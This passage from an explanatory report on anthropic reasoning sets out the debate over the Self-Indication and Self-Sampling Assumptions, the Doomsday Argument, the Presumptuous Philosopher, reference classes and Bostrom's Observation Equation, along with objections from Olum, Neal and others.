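The philosopher Dennis Dieks first used this idea against the Doomsday Argument in 1992, though Bostrom thinks he did not explain it very clearly. In 1994 the physicists Tomáš Kopf, Pavel Krtouš and Don Page showed that the cancellation is exact, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have discovered it independently. Olum then gave a clear version and tried to answer the objections to SIA. In the *Preprint archive*, Bostrom calls Dieks a "closet supporter of SIA" who would vigorously deny being one.

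Greenberg raised a similar objection. He argued that your place in history can be random only if your chance of being born increases with the total number of humans. Bostrom denies this. Using SSA means reasoning as if you were a random member of the people who exist, and it requires no assumption about your chance of being among them.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom thinks the best thing about SIA is that it cancels the Doomsday Argument, but that this is a poor reason to accept it if the argument can be avoided another way. His main objection is that SIA gives absurd results when people do not know their birth ranks. Suppose that in Incubator, heads produces a million people instead of two. Under SIA, you should be 99.9999% sure of heads before you learn your birth rank. Even if heads had only a one-in-a-thousand chance, you should still be about 99.9% sure of it.

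His best-known example is the Presumptuous Philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have two theories of the universe left, and the evidence favours neither. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. Birth ranks cannot cancel this result, because nobody knows how many observers elsewhere in the universe came before us.

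SIA has an even more extreme consequence when one theory implies a finite number of observers and another an infinite number: it makes the infinite theory certain, as long as that theory has some probability to begin with. Bostrom thinks scientists have to investigate whether the universe is infinite, and that nobody can settle the question just by noticing that they exist.

Bostrom also tries to explain where SIA goes wrong. Suppose a messenger picked someone at random from all *possible* people, checked whether that person existed, and reported that they did. This would be evidence that many people exist, because the answer could have been no. But you could never have discovered that you did not exist. Only actual people can treat themselves as samples, so Bostrom says you should reason as if you were drawn only from actual people. On his view, your existence counts against theories on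 which there would probably be no observers at all, but it does not favour a trillion observers over a million.

### Olum's defence

Olum thinks that possible and actual people should count in the same way, and he compares two experiments to show why. In both, a coin toss decides whether ten people (heads) or a thousand (tails) go into numbered rooms, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

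| How you came to take part | Probability of heads before seeing your room number | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter picked everyone at random from a very large pool | about 1% | 50% |
| You had a guaranteed place, whichever way the coin fell | 50% | about 99% |

The Doomsday Argument treats your existence like a guaranteed place. Olum objects that not everyone can have this guarantee. At most nine others could have had it, so if there are a thousand people, most of them must have started with different information from you. In the real world nobody seems to have such a guarantee, so he thinks our situation is like being picked from the pool. Bostrom could reply that people left in the pool know they were not picked, while possible people who never exist know nothing, but the two sides disagree about whether that difference matters.

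Olum also points to a jump in Bostrom's probabilities. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces a smaller number, which you know. If heads produces nobody, your existence rules it out, but if it produces even one person, Bostrom gives heads a probability of 50% before you learn anything else about yourself. With SIA, the probability of heads falls smoothly towards zero as that number falls.

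He accepts that the Presumptuous Philosopher is right if the two theories start out about equally probable. But he suggests that a theory might deserve a lower initial probability the larger the universe it describes. Suppose a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises to give you ten tomorrow. You refuse, and you would still refuse if he promised ten million. You seem to find a promise less credible the more it offers, and perhaps we should treat theories that describe large universes the same way.

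Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply that scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, not theories with little matter. Cosmologists are willing to believe in an enormous or infinite universe. Bostrom and Ćirković then change the example so that both theories describe universes of the same size, but one has a trillion times as many observers per unit of space, so a penalty for size no longer helps. The philosopher bets on the crowded universe and loses. Since the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of error, he still gives the emptier universe a probability of only about one in a million, and he makes the same bet again. Olum could penalise theories for the number of observers instead of size, but that would cancel SIA and bring back the Doomsday Argument. Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that "SIA is a blind alley."

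The lost bet is less damaging than it sounds, because Bostrom and Ćirković chose the outcome, and Bostrom says of the Cro-Magnon man that a sound method can mislead someone in unusual circumstances. Their argument against the size penalty is much stronger, and leaves supporters of SIA little choice but to say the philosopher is right.

### The debate since 2003

Some philosophers have tried to show that the Presumptuous Philosopher can cancel the effect of SIA without knowing his birth rank. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that a doomsday calculation can work without it. The philosopher needs to know only that he is in a region with the same number of observers on both theories. A random observer is a trillion times more likely to be in that region if the universe is the smaller one, which cancels the effect of SIA. Bradley (2005), in *No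 doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defends Bostrom against this argument. Bostrom himself objects that every observer is in some region, so everyone would have the same reason to favour the smaller universe, whatever they saw there.

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, nevertheless builds on Monton's idea. He argues that knowing "I am here now" is enough to cancel SIA. If you are the only person at this place and time, whether humanity's future is short or long, then you already know that you come before anyone who would exist only in the long future. Learning your exact birth rank adds nothing, so the Doomsday Argument fails. But Mogensen thinks a similar argument succeeds. We may be among the few people with real influence over whether humanity survives. Being one of them would be much less unusual if humanity ended soon, and SIA cannot cancel this second shift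 because it has already cancelled the first. One could avoid this conclusion by doubting that we have so much influence. All this depends on "I am here now" being evidence about the size of the population, and Bostrom's objection to Monton seems to apply here too.

Adelstein defends SIA more directly, arguing that anyone who rejects it must make absurd predictions. Suppose a device will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, and humanity will otherwise almost certainly have a vast future. Without SIA, our early birth ranks raise the probability of 47 from 2% to about 95% if the long future would contain a thousand times as many people as the short one. SIA avoids this because it leaves the chances of such future events unchanged. It can make us confident about *past* events that led to more people, but Adelstein finds that less strange, since we often infer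 unlikely past events from what we see now.

He adds that SSA can be presumptuous too. If archaeologists found strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people very similar to us had lived, SSA would give a philosopher reason to reject that evidence, because it would be surprising to be born after so many others. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects SIA merely because it can override scientific evidence.

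Adelstein's claim that only SIA avoids the doomsday shift is harder to accept. To support it, he imagines an Adam who does not yet know that he is the first human. Without SIA, learning this must make Adam more confident that he will have few descendants. The reasoning is sound for someone who starts out ignorant of his place in history, but none of us has ever been ignorant in that way. Adelstein also rejects Bostrom's approach of choosing a narrower reference class.

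*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) gives a different argument for SIA. It considers cases in which people wake without knowing how many others have woken, or when. If people don't let the number of awakenings change their probabilities, two who have woken together may still have to disagree about a matter of fact, even though they can share everything they know. The author considers this a more fundamental problem than the Presumptuous Philosopher.

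SIA also has awkward consequences. Adelstein accepts that it gives us reason to believe that every possible person exists. He also discusses Katja Grace's argument that SIA predicts a different kind of doomsday. We see no sign of other civilisations, so something must stop most planets from producing ones that spread through space. There would be more observers like us if this obstacle came after civilisations reached our stage, so SIA favours an obstacle that we have yet to face. Adelstein replies that this may not follow if there are infinitely many people either way. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), SIA favours a universe crowded with civilisations, so its supporters need to explain why we have not found any.

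Other critics reject both assumptions. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues that random sampling requires a known process of selection, and that nothing selected you. He compares the two theories in the Presumptuous Philosopher to two possible wolf packs, one of five wolves and one of ten. If only one pack exists and someone was bound to show you a wolf from it, you learn nothing about the pack's size from seeing one. If both packs exist and you spot a wolf at random, it is more likely to come from the larger one. Burock thinks our existence is like the first case, and that SIA therefore does not apply.

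But this is the same as the choice between Olum's two experiments, and Burock simply assumes that we had a guaranteed place. He also argues that if observers have indistinguishable experiences, their number should not affect the probabilities. This argument is weak, because if an urn contains 999 identical white marbles and one black one, you should expect to draw a white marble even though you can't tell the white ones apart.

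Brewer and colleagues answer the demand for a selection process differently. They argue that if a prize is behind one of three doors, you can give each door a probability of one third without believing that anyone chose the door at random. They agree with Burock that the reasoning is not specific to conscious observers, since you could apply it to rocks. But they keep the random draw and combine it with the probability that someone exactly like you exists.

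Their method supports Bostrom's view of SIA. Your existence shows that the universe probably had to produce at least one observer, but it gives no further support to theories with more observers. The method also brings back the Doomsday Argument. If you count your birth rank among the facts that define you, the probability that someone exactly like you exists does not increase with the total population, and the random draw still favours smaller totals. Brewer and colleagues call this effect modest, but it is the full factor of a thousand when comparing a total of 200 billion humans with one of 200 trillion.

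## The reference class and Bostrom's verdict

SSA doesn't specify who belongs to your reference class. An example made up for this report shows how much this choice matters. It uses Bostrom's two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, and his 5% prior for the smaller one. The first 200 billion humans all belong to your class. Those born later may differ so much from you, in body or mind, that only some or none of them belong.

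| Share of the later people who count | Members of your class if the total is 200 trillion | Posterior probability of the 200 billion total |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 trillion | about 98% |
| 1% | about 2.2 trillion | about 37% |
| None | 200 billion | 5% |

In the middle row, the longer history contains about 11 times as many members of your reference class as the shorter one, so your birth rank multiplies the odds of the shorter history by 11 instead of 1,000. In the last row, both histories contain the same number of members, so your rank does not favor either one.

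### Leslie's free choice of class

Leslie suggested that perhaps not much depends on the choice of reference class. He thought that the next few centuries would be heavily populated if humanity avoided disaster, and he saw little chance that human thought would move into machines in that time. The argument could therefore still apply to the risks of those centuries. Bostrom replies in *The Doomsday Argument* that many people who had thought seriously about such machines expected them before 2050.

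Leslie also proposed that we may choose the reference class more or less as we like. Suppose the balls in an urn range from pale pink to dark purple, and you want to know how many are red. You can decide which shades count as red, check whether the ball you drew is one of them, and calculate as before. If you chose a different definition, you would be answering a different question. Similarly, Leslie thought it was fine either to count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human or to leave them out.

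This freedom seems to allow absurd predictions. If your reference class contains only people born on the same day as you or later, you are at its beginning, and you should expect humanity to end almost at once. Leslie, who credits Carter with the idea, responds by adjusting the prior. Someone born with a full knowledge of human history would have thought it extremely unlikely that humanity would end that week, so even a large shift toward that outcome would leave its probability small.

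Bostrom shows that this does not work in general. Suppose you are sure that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. From ordinary evidence, you estimate a 25% probability that this will happen before 2100. You could now apply the Doomsday Argument to all humans, or only to humans who know about Crick and Watson. The second class has existed only since 1953, so future members would make up more of it and the shift would be larger. The same 25% prior would therefore lead to two different probabilities for the same event. You could choose a different prior for each class to make the results agree, but those priors would no longer be your estimates from ordinary evidence.

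Bostrom also considers a haemophiliac who uses the argument to predict how many haemophiliacs there will ever be. This looks reasonable if we assume haemophiliacs will remain a roughly constant fraction of humanity. But gene therapy might eliminate the condition long before humanity ends. A haemophiliac does not seem to have special reason to expect this just because it would make their place among all haemophiliacs less unusual.

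The choice of reference class affects the answer as well as the question, and a person cannot use several classes for the same calculation.

### Eve, Adam and Quantum Joe

The universal reference class, which contains every intelligent observer past, present and future, avoids arbitrary choices of this kind. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom argues that it has consequences most people will not accept.

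In his main example, Adam and Eve are the first two humans. They know that if Eve has a child, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. If Eve has a child, they will turn out to have been the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable for a random person. If she does not, they will have been the only two people, and their early birth ranks are certain. Suppose that the ordinary chance of pregnancy is one half, and that a child would lead to more than two billion people. By SSA, the probability of being among the first two is then less than 10⁻⁹ if she has a child and 1 if she does not:

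P(child | among the first two) < (0.5 × 10⁻⁹) / (0.5 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁹.

Eve should therefore think that her risk of pregnancy is less than one in a billion. The calculation outweighs her medical knowledge, even if she has, as Bostrom supposes, a huge pool of statistics about human reproduction collected from human drones who do not count as observers. Bostrom (2005) points out that this reasoning has the same structure as the Doomsday Argument but a conclusion even harder to accept.

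Two other cases make the strangeness more obvious:

- In Lazy Adam, the couple firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of this is one in ten thousand, but Adam can put his feet up and be almost certain that the deer will come.
- Quantum Joe is alone in the universe and has a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless a quantum device outputs a zero. Physics gives a zero a probability of 10%, but by SSA Joe should be about 99.9% sure of it.

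Bostrom denies that SSA implies Adam can summon deer by willpower. Adam's intention is a sign that a deer will come, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but it does not cause the deer's arrival. An observer outside the reference class who knew the same facts would still put the chance at one in ten thousand. If Adam had tried the plan, almost certainly no deer would have appeared. His expectation of a deer would have been rational but wrong, and we can see this only because we know that many people lived after him.

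Bostrom's defence removes the psychic powers but leaves the odd advice. Leslie generally accepts consequences of this kind, but he makes an exception for Eve because he thinks the world is indeterministic and SSA works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is already as good as settled. Bostrom does not think determinism matters here. He adds that we can in any case judge SSA by what it would imply if we knew the world was deterministic, and Eve's conclusion would be just as hard to believe.

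### Observer-moments

The paradoxes arise when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, which is also when the choice of reference class matters. Bostrom's solution, in *Observation Selection Theory*, is to let the class change with a person's situation. To do this, he applies the random draw to observer-moments, which are brief time-segments of observers. His Strong Self-Sampling Assumption is that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

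A simple case shows why moments are useful. A man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists, spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. He knows the set-up but cannot remember how long he has been there. At any moment he should be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1. The result is the same whether each moment lasts five seconds or an hour, as long as all moments are equally long.

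Bostrom then returns to Incubator with version III. As before, heads produces a man with a black beard and a man with a white beard, and tails produces only a man with a black beard. Each man spends one hour in the dark and one with the lights on. If each hour is one observer-moment, there are four moments on heads and two on tails. How confident should you be that the coin fell heads when you see that your beard is black?

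If all the moments belong to one class, the probability of heads is 1/3. Someone knows that his beard is black in one of every four moments if the coin landed heads, but in one of every two if it landed tails. This is the same shift as in the Doomsday Argument.

Suppose instead that the moments in the dark form one class, the moments of knowing one's beard is black form another, and the moments of knowing it is white form a third. Once you know your beard is black, everyone in your class has a black beard, whichever way the coin fell. Your observation is therefore certain on both hypotheses, and the probability of each is 1/2. It is also 1/2 in the dark, so Bostrom has not brought in the Self-Indication Assumption.

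The earlier argument for 1/3, however, starts in the dark, where you would say that if your beard is black, the probability of heads is 1/3. When the lights come on and you see a black beard, it seems that you should adopt that figure. Bostrom replies that your evidence has also changed in other ways. In the dark you knew that you were in the first hour, which is no longer true. The statement "This observer-moment has a black beard" was also about an earlier moment than the one it refers to now. Because of these changes, you need not adopt the earlier figure.

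This makes separate classes permissible, but it doesn't make them compulsory. Someone who prefers a single class can still answer 1/3.

### The Observation Equation

Bostrom turns this into a general formula, which gives an answer once you have chosen a reference class. In the printed book, Bostrom calls it the Observation Equation:

P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(w_σ) / |Ω_σ ∩ Ω(w_σ)|

The sum runs over every possible observer-moment σ that belongs to both Ω_h and Ω_e. The symbols have the following meanings:

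- P(h | e) is the probability that the person reasoning should give to hypothesis h on evidence e.
- Ω_h and Ω_e are the sets of possible observer-moments for which h and e are true.
- w_σ is the possible world that contains σ, and P(w_σ) is its prior probability.
- Ω_σ is the reference class of σ, and Ω(w_σ) is the set of all observer-moments in its world. The denominator is therefore the number of members of that class in that world.
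- γ is the same sum taken over all of Ω_e, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In words, you assign each moment you might be living through the prior probability of its world, divided by the number of moments in that world that are in its reference class. You then add up these values for the moments at which the hypothesis is true.

In Incubator, two possible moments fit the evidence of a black beard, one on heads and one on tails. With separate reference classes, each moment's share is 1/2 divided by 1, so the probability of heads is 1/2. With a single class, the shares are 1/2 divided by 4 on heads and 1/2 divided by 2 on tails, or 1/8 and 1/4, so the probability of heads is 1/3. The equation does not favor either answer.

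### How narrow can the class be?

The simplest way to avoid all the paradoxes would be to limit the reference class to observer-moments that you cannot tell apart from your own. Bostrom argues that this class is too narrow, using an example called Blackbeards and Whitebeards. Three men are in three rooms, and two theories about their beards are equally probable to begin with. On the first theory, two of the men have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. Knowing that your own beard is black should raise the probability of the first theory to 2/3. But if your reference class contains only men with black beards, everyone in it has a black beard on either theory, so the probability stays at 1/2.

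The same problem arises in science if the universe is very large. *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002) explains that random processes, such as radiation from black holes, have a tiny chance of producing a brain in any given state. In a large enough universe, every possible observation is therefore made by someone, including many "freak observers" whose experiences are illusions. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. On a theory that puts it at 3.1 kelvin, a few deluded observers would still see 2.7, so we can't distinguish the two theories just by knowing that someone sees 2.7. Seeing 2.7 counts against the second theory because so few observers would see it if that theory were true. To take account of this, your reference class must include people who see something else.

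However, Bostrom shows in *Observation Selection Theory Applied* that the class only needs to be wide enough to include observer-moments slightly different from your own. Most observers see roughly the true temperature, so even a fairly narrow class contains far more people who see 2.7 if that is the right value than if it is not.

Bostrom therefore sets a lower limit on the class, and also an upper limit for anyone who rejects the advice to Eve. He adds that arbitrary differences should not put people in separate classes. He suspects that the choice of class within these limits will always be partly subjective. He compares it to the choice of a prior, where reasonable people with the same evidence can also differ.

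### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom words his verdict differently in different chapters. In chapter 6 he writes that he thinks the Doomsday Argument "ultimately fails", in chapter 10 he calls it "inconclusive", and in chapter 11 he describes it as "non-compelling", especially in its more ambitious versions.

These statements are consistent if the argument is meant to prove that every reasonable person should expect a shorter future. It fails because a reasonable person can use a reference class that leaves out most of the distant future. But Bostrom has not shown that the conclusion is false, or that people who accept it are irrational. Someone who uses the universal class and accepts the advice to Eve can still accept the Doomsday Argument.

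Bostrom holds that a scientific argument should work for any reference class a reasonable person might choose. The argument about freak observers easily meets this standard. The Doomsday Argument needs a much more inclusive class because it must cover people in the distant future, who may have different beliefs and concerns, and perhaps minds that run on different physical structures.

In a footnote, *Observation Selection Theory Applied* makes an exception for futures with vast numbers of people *very similar to us*. The argument gives stronger grounds for doubting these futures, since even a moderately inclusive reference class would contain those people. This does not make early extinction likely. If the 95% prior for 200 trillion humans is divided equally between a future in which the later people are like us and one in which they are too different to count, the probability of the first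 falls from 47.5% to about 0.1%. Most of that probability goes to the second, which rises from 47.5% to about 90%. The probability that there will be only 200 billion humans rises from 5% to just under 10%.

### Is the solution ad hoc?

Christian Wüthrich, reviewing Bostrom's book in *Philosophy of Science*, warmly recommended it to everyone in the field. The solution nevertheless has some serious difficulties.

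Bostrom draws the boundary of the reference class differently in his two examples about beards. A man who knows that his beard is black and a man who knows that his is white can belong to different classes in Incubator, but must belong to the same class in Blackbeards and Whitebeards. *Observation Selection Theory* contains a possible explanation. In Incubator, the man with the white beard can deduce that the coin fell heads, so he no longer faces the other man's problem. In Blackbeards and Whitebeards, none of the men knows which theory is true. Bostrom suggests that a class might consist of observer-moments that apply the same rule to the same kind of problem, but he admits that it is hard to say when two people are applying the same rule.

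This explanation also conflicts with his footnote. Anyone born after the first 200 billion humans will know that the total is not 200 billion. Like the man with the white beard, they do not face our problem, so they would be outside our class however similar they were to us. The argument would then give us no reason to doubt even a future full of such people. The class would also depend on which totals we were comparing, although Bostrom criticised Leslie for letting it depend on the question. If the class depends on similarity of mind instead, the footnote makes sense, but it is hard to see why one belief about a beard should put the men in Incubator in different classes.

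Changing classes can also cost money. Suppose a bookmaker sells each man in Incubator a ticket in the dark that pays $1 if the coin fell tails, with a full refund if his beard turns out to be white. The men consider 67 cents a fair price, because they give tails a probability of 2/3 if their beard is black. When the lights come on, a man with a black beard who uses separate classes values the ticket at 50 cents and sells it back at that price. He loses 17 cents however the coin fell, and he could have predicted this. With a single class, he would still value the ticket at 67 cents and would lose nothing.

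Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, defends a model of a similar puzzle against the charge that it violates the Bayesian rule for updating on evidence. He argues that the model is consistent with the rule once we account for information about who we are and what time it is. This supports his claim that the man in Incubator has not misapplied the rule, but the man still loses 17 cents. The loss matters less for the Doomsday Argument, because people who have always known their place in history had no earlier probabilities for a bookmaker to exploit.

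### Doing without a reference class

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, objects to Bostrom's comparison between reference classes and priors. He argues that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas the choice of a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, so it should not affect what we believe about human extinction. This is a strong objection. Bostrom can reply that reasonable people differ in both choices, but that does not explain why a decision about whom to count should be evidence about the future.

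Neal also argues that people who can share all their information should not reach different conclusions merely because they use different reference classes. Suppose two theories, A and B, are equally probable, and there are two kinds of observers, X and Y. Both theories predict ten Xs, but A predicts ten Ys and B predicts a hundred. Each X has a different Y as a companion. An X who counts only Xs gives theory A a probability of 50%, because every X has a companion on either theory. A Y who has a companion and counts only Ys gives theory A about 91%, because a Y is ten times as likely to have a companion on A as on B. The two can discuss everything they know and still disagree. If both use a class that contains all the Xs and Ys, they agree on about 85%.

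Bostrom could reply that the companions have different information, because one knows "I am an X" and the other knows "I am a Y". He explains in a similar way why Adam and an outside observer may disagree about the deer. But if Neal is right that companions should agree, people cannot freely choose narrow reference classes to escape the Doomsday Argument.

Neal's own method uses only the probability that *someone* with all your memories exists, so it needs no reference class. In universes that are not too large, it gives the same results as SSA combined with the Self-Indication Assumption. It therefore supports the Presumptuous Philosopher when two theories describe equally large universes with different densities of observers, and Neal accepts this result.

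Neal's method has a problem in very large universes. If a universe is so big that someone with your memories is bound to exist whatever the laws of physics are, your memories give you no evidence for one theory over another, and the problem of freak observers returns. Neal responds mainly by considering universes too small to contain two observers with exactly the same memories, though he discusses infinite ones separately. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, agrees with Neal that Bostrom's class is arbitrary, and adds that it corresponds to nothing physically real. But Tomasik finds that Neal's method works well only in small, finite cases. Bostrom developed his theory partly for infinite universes, and Neal's method cannot yet fully replace it there.
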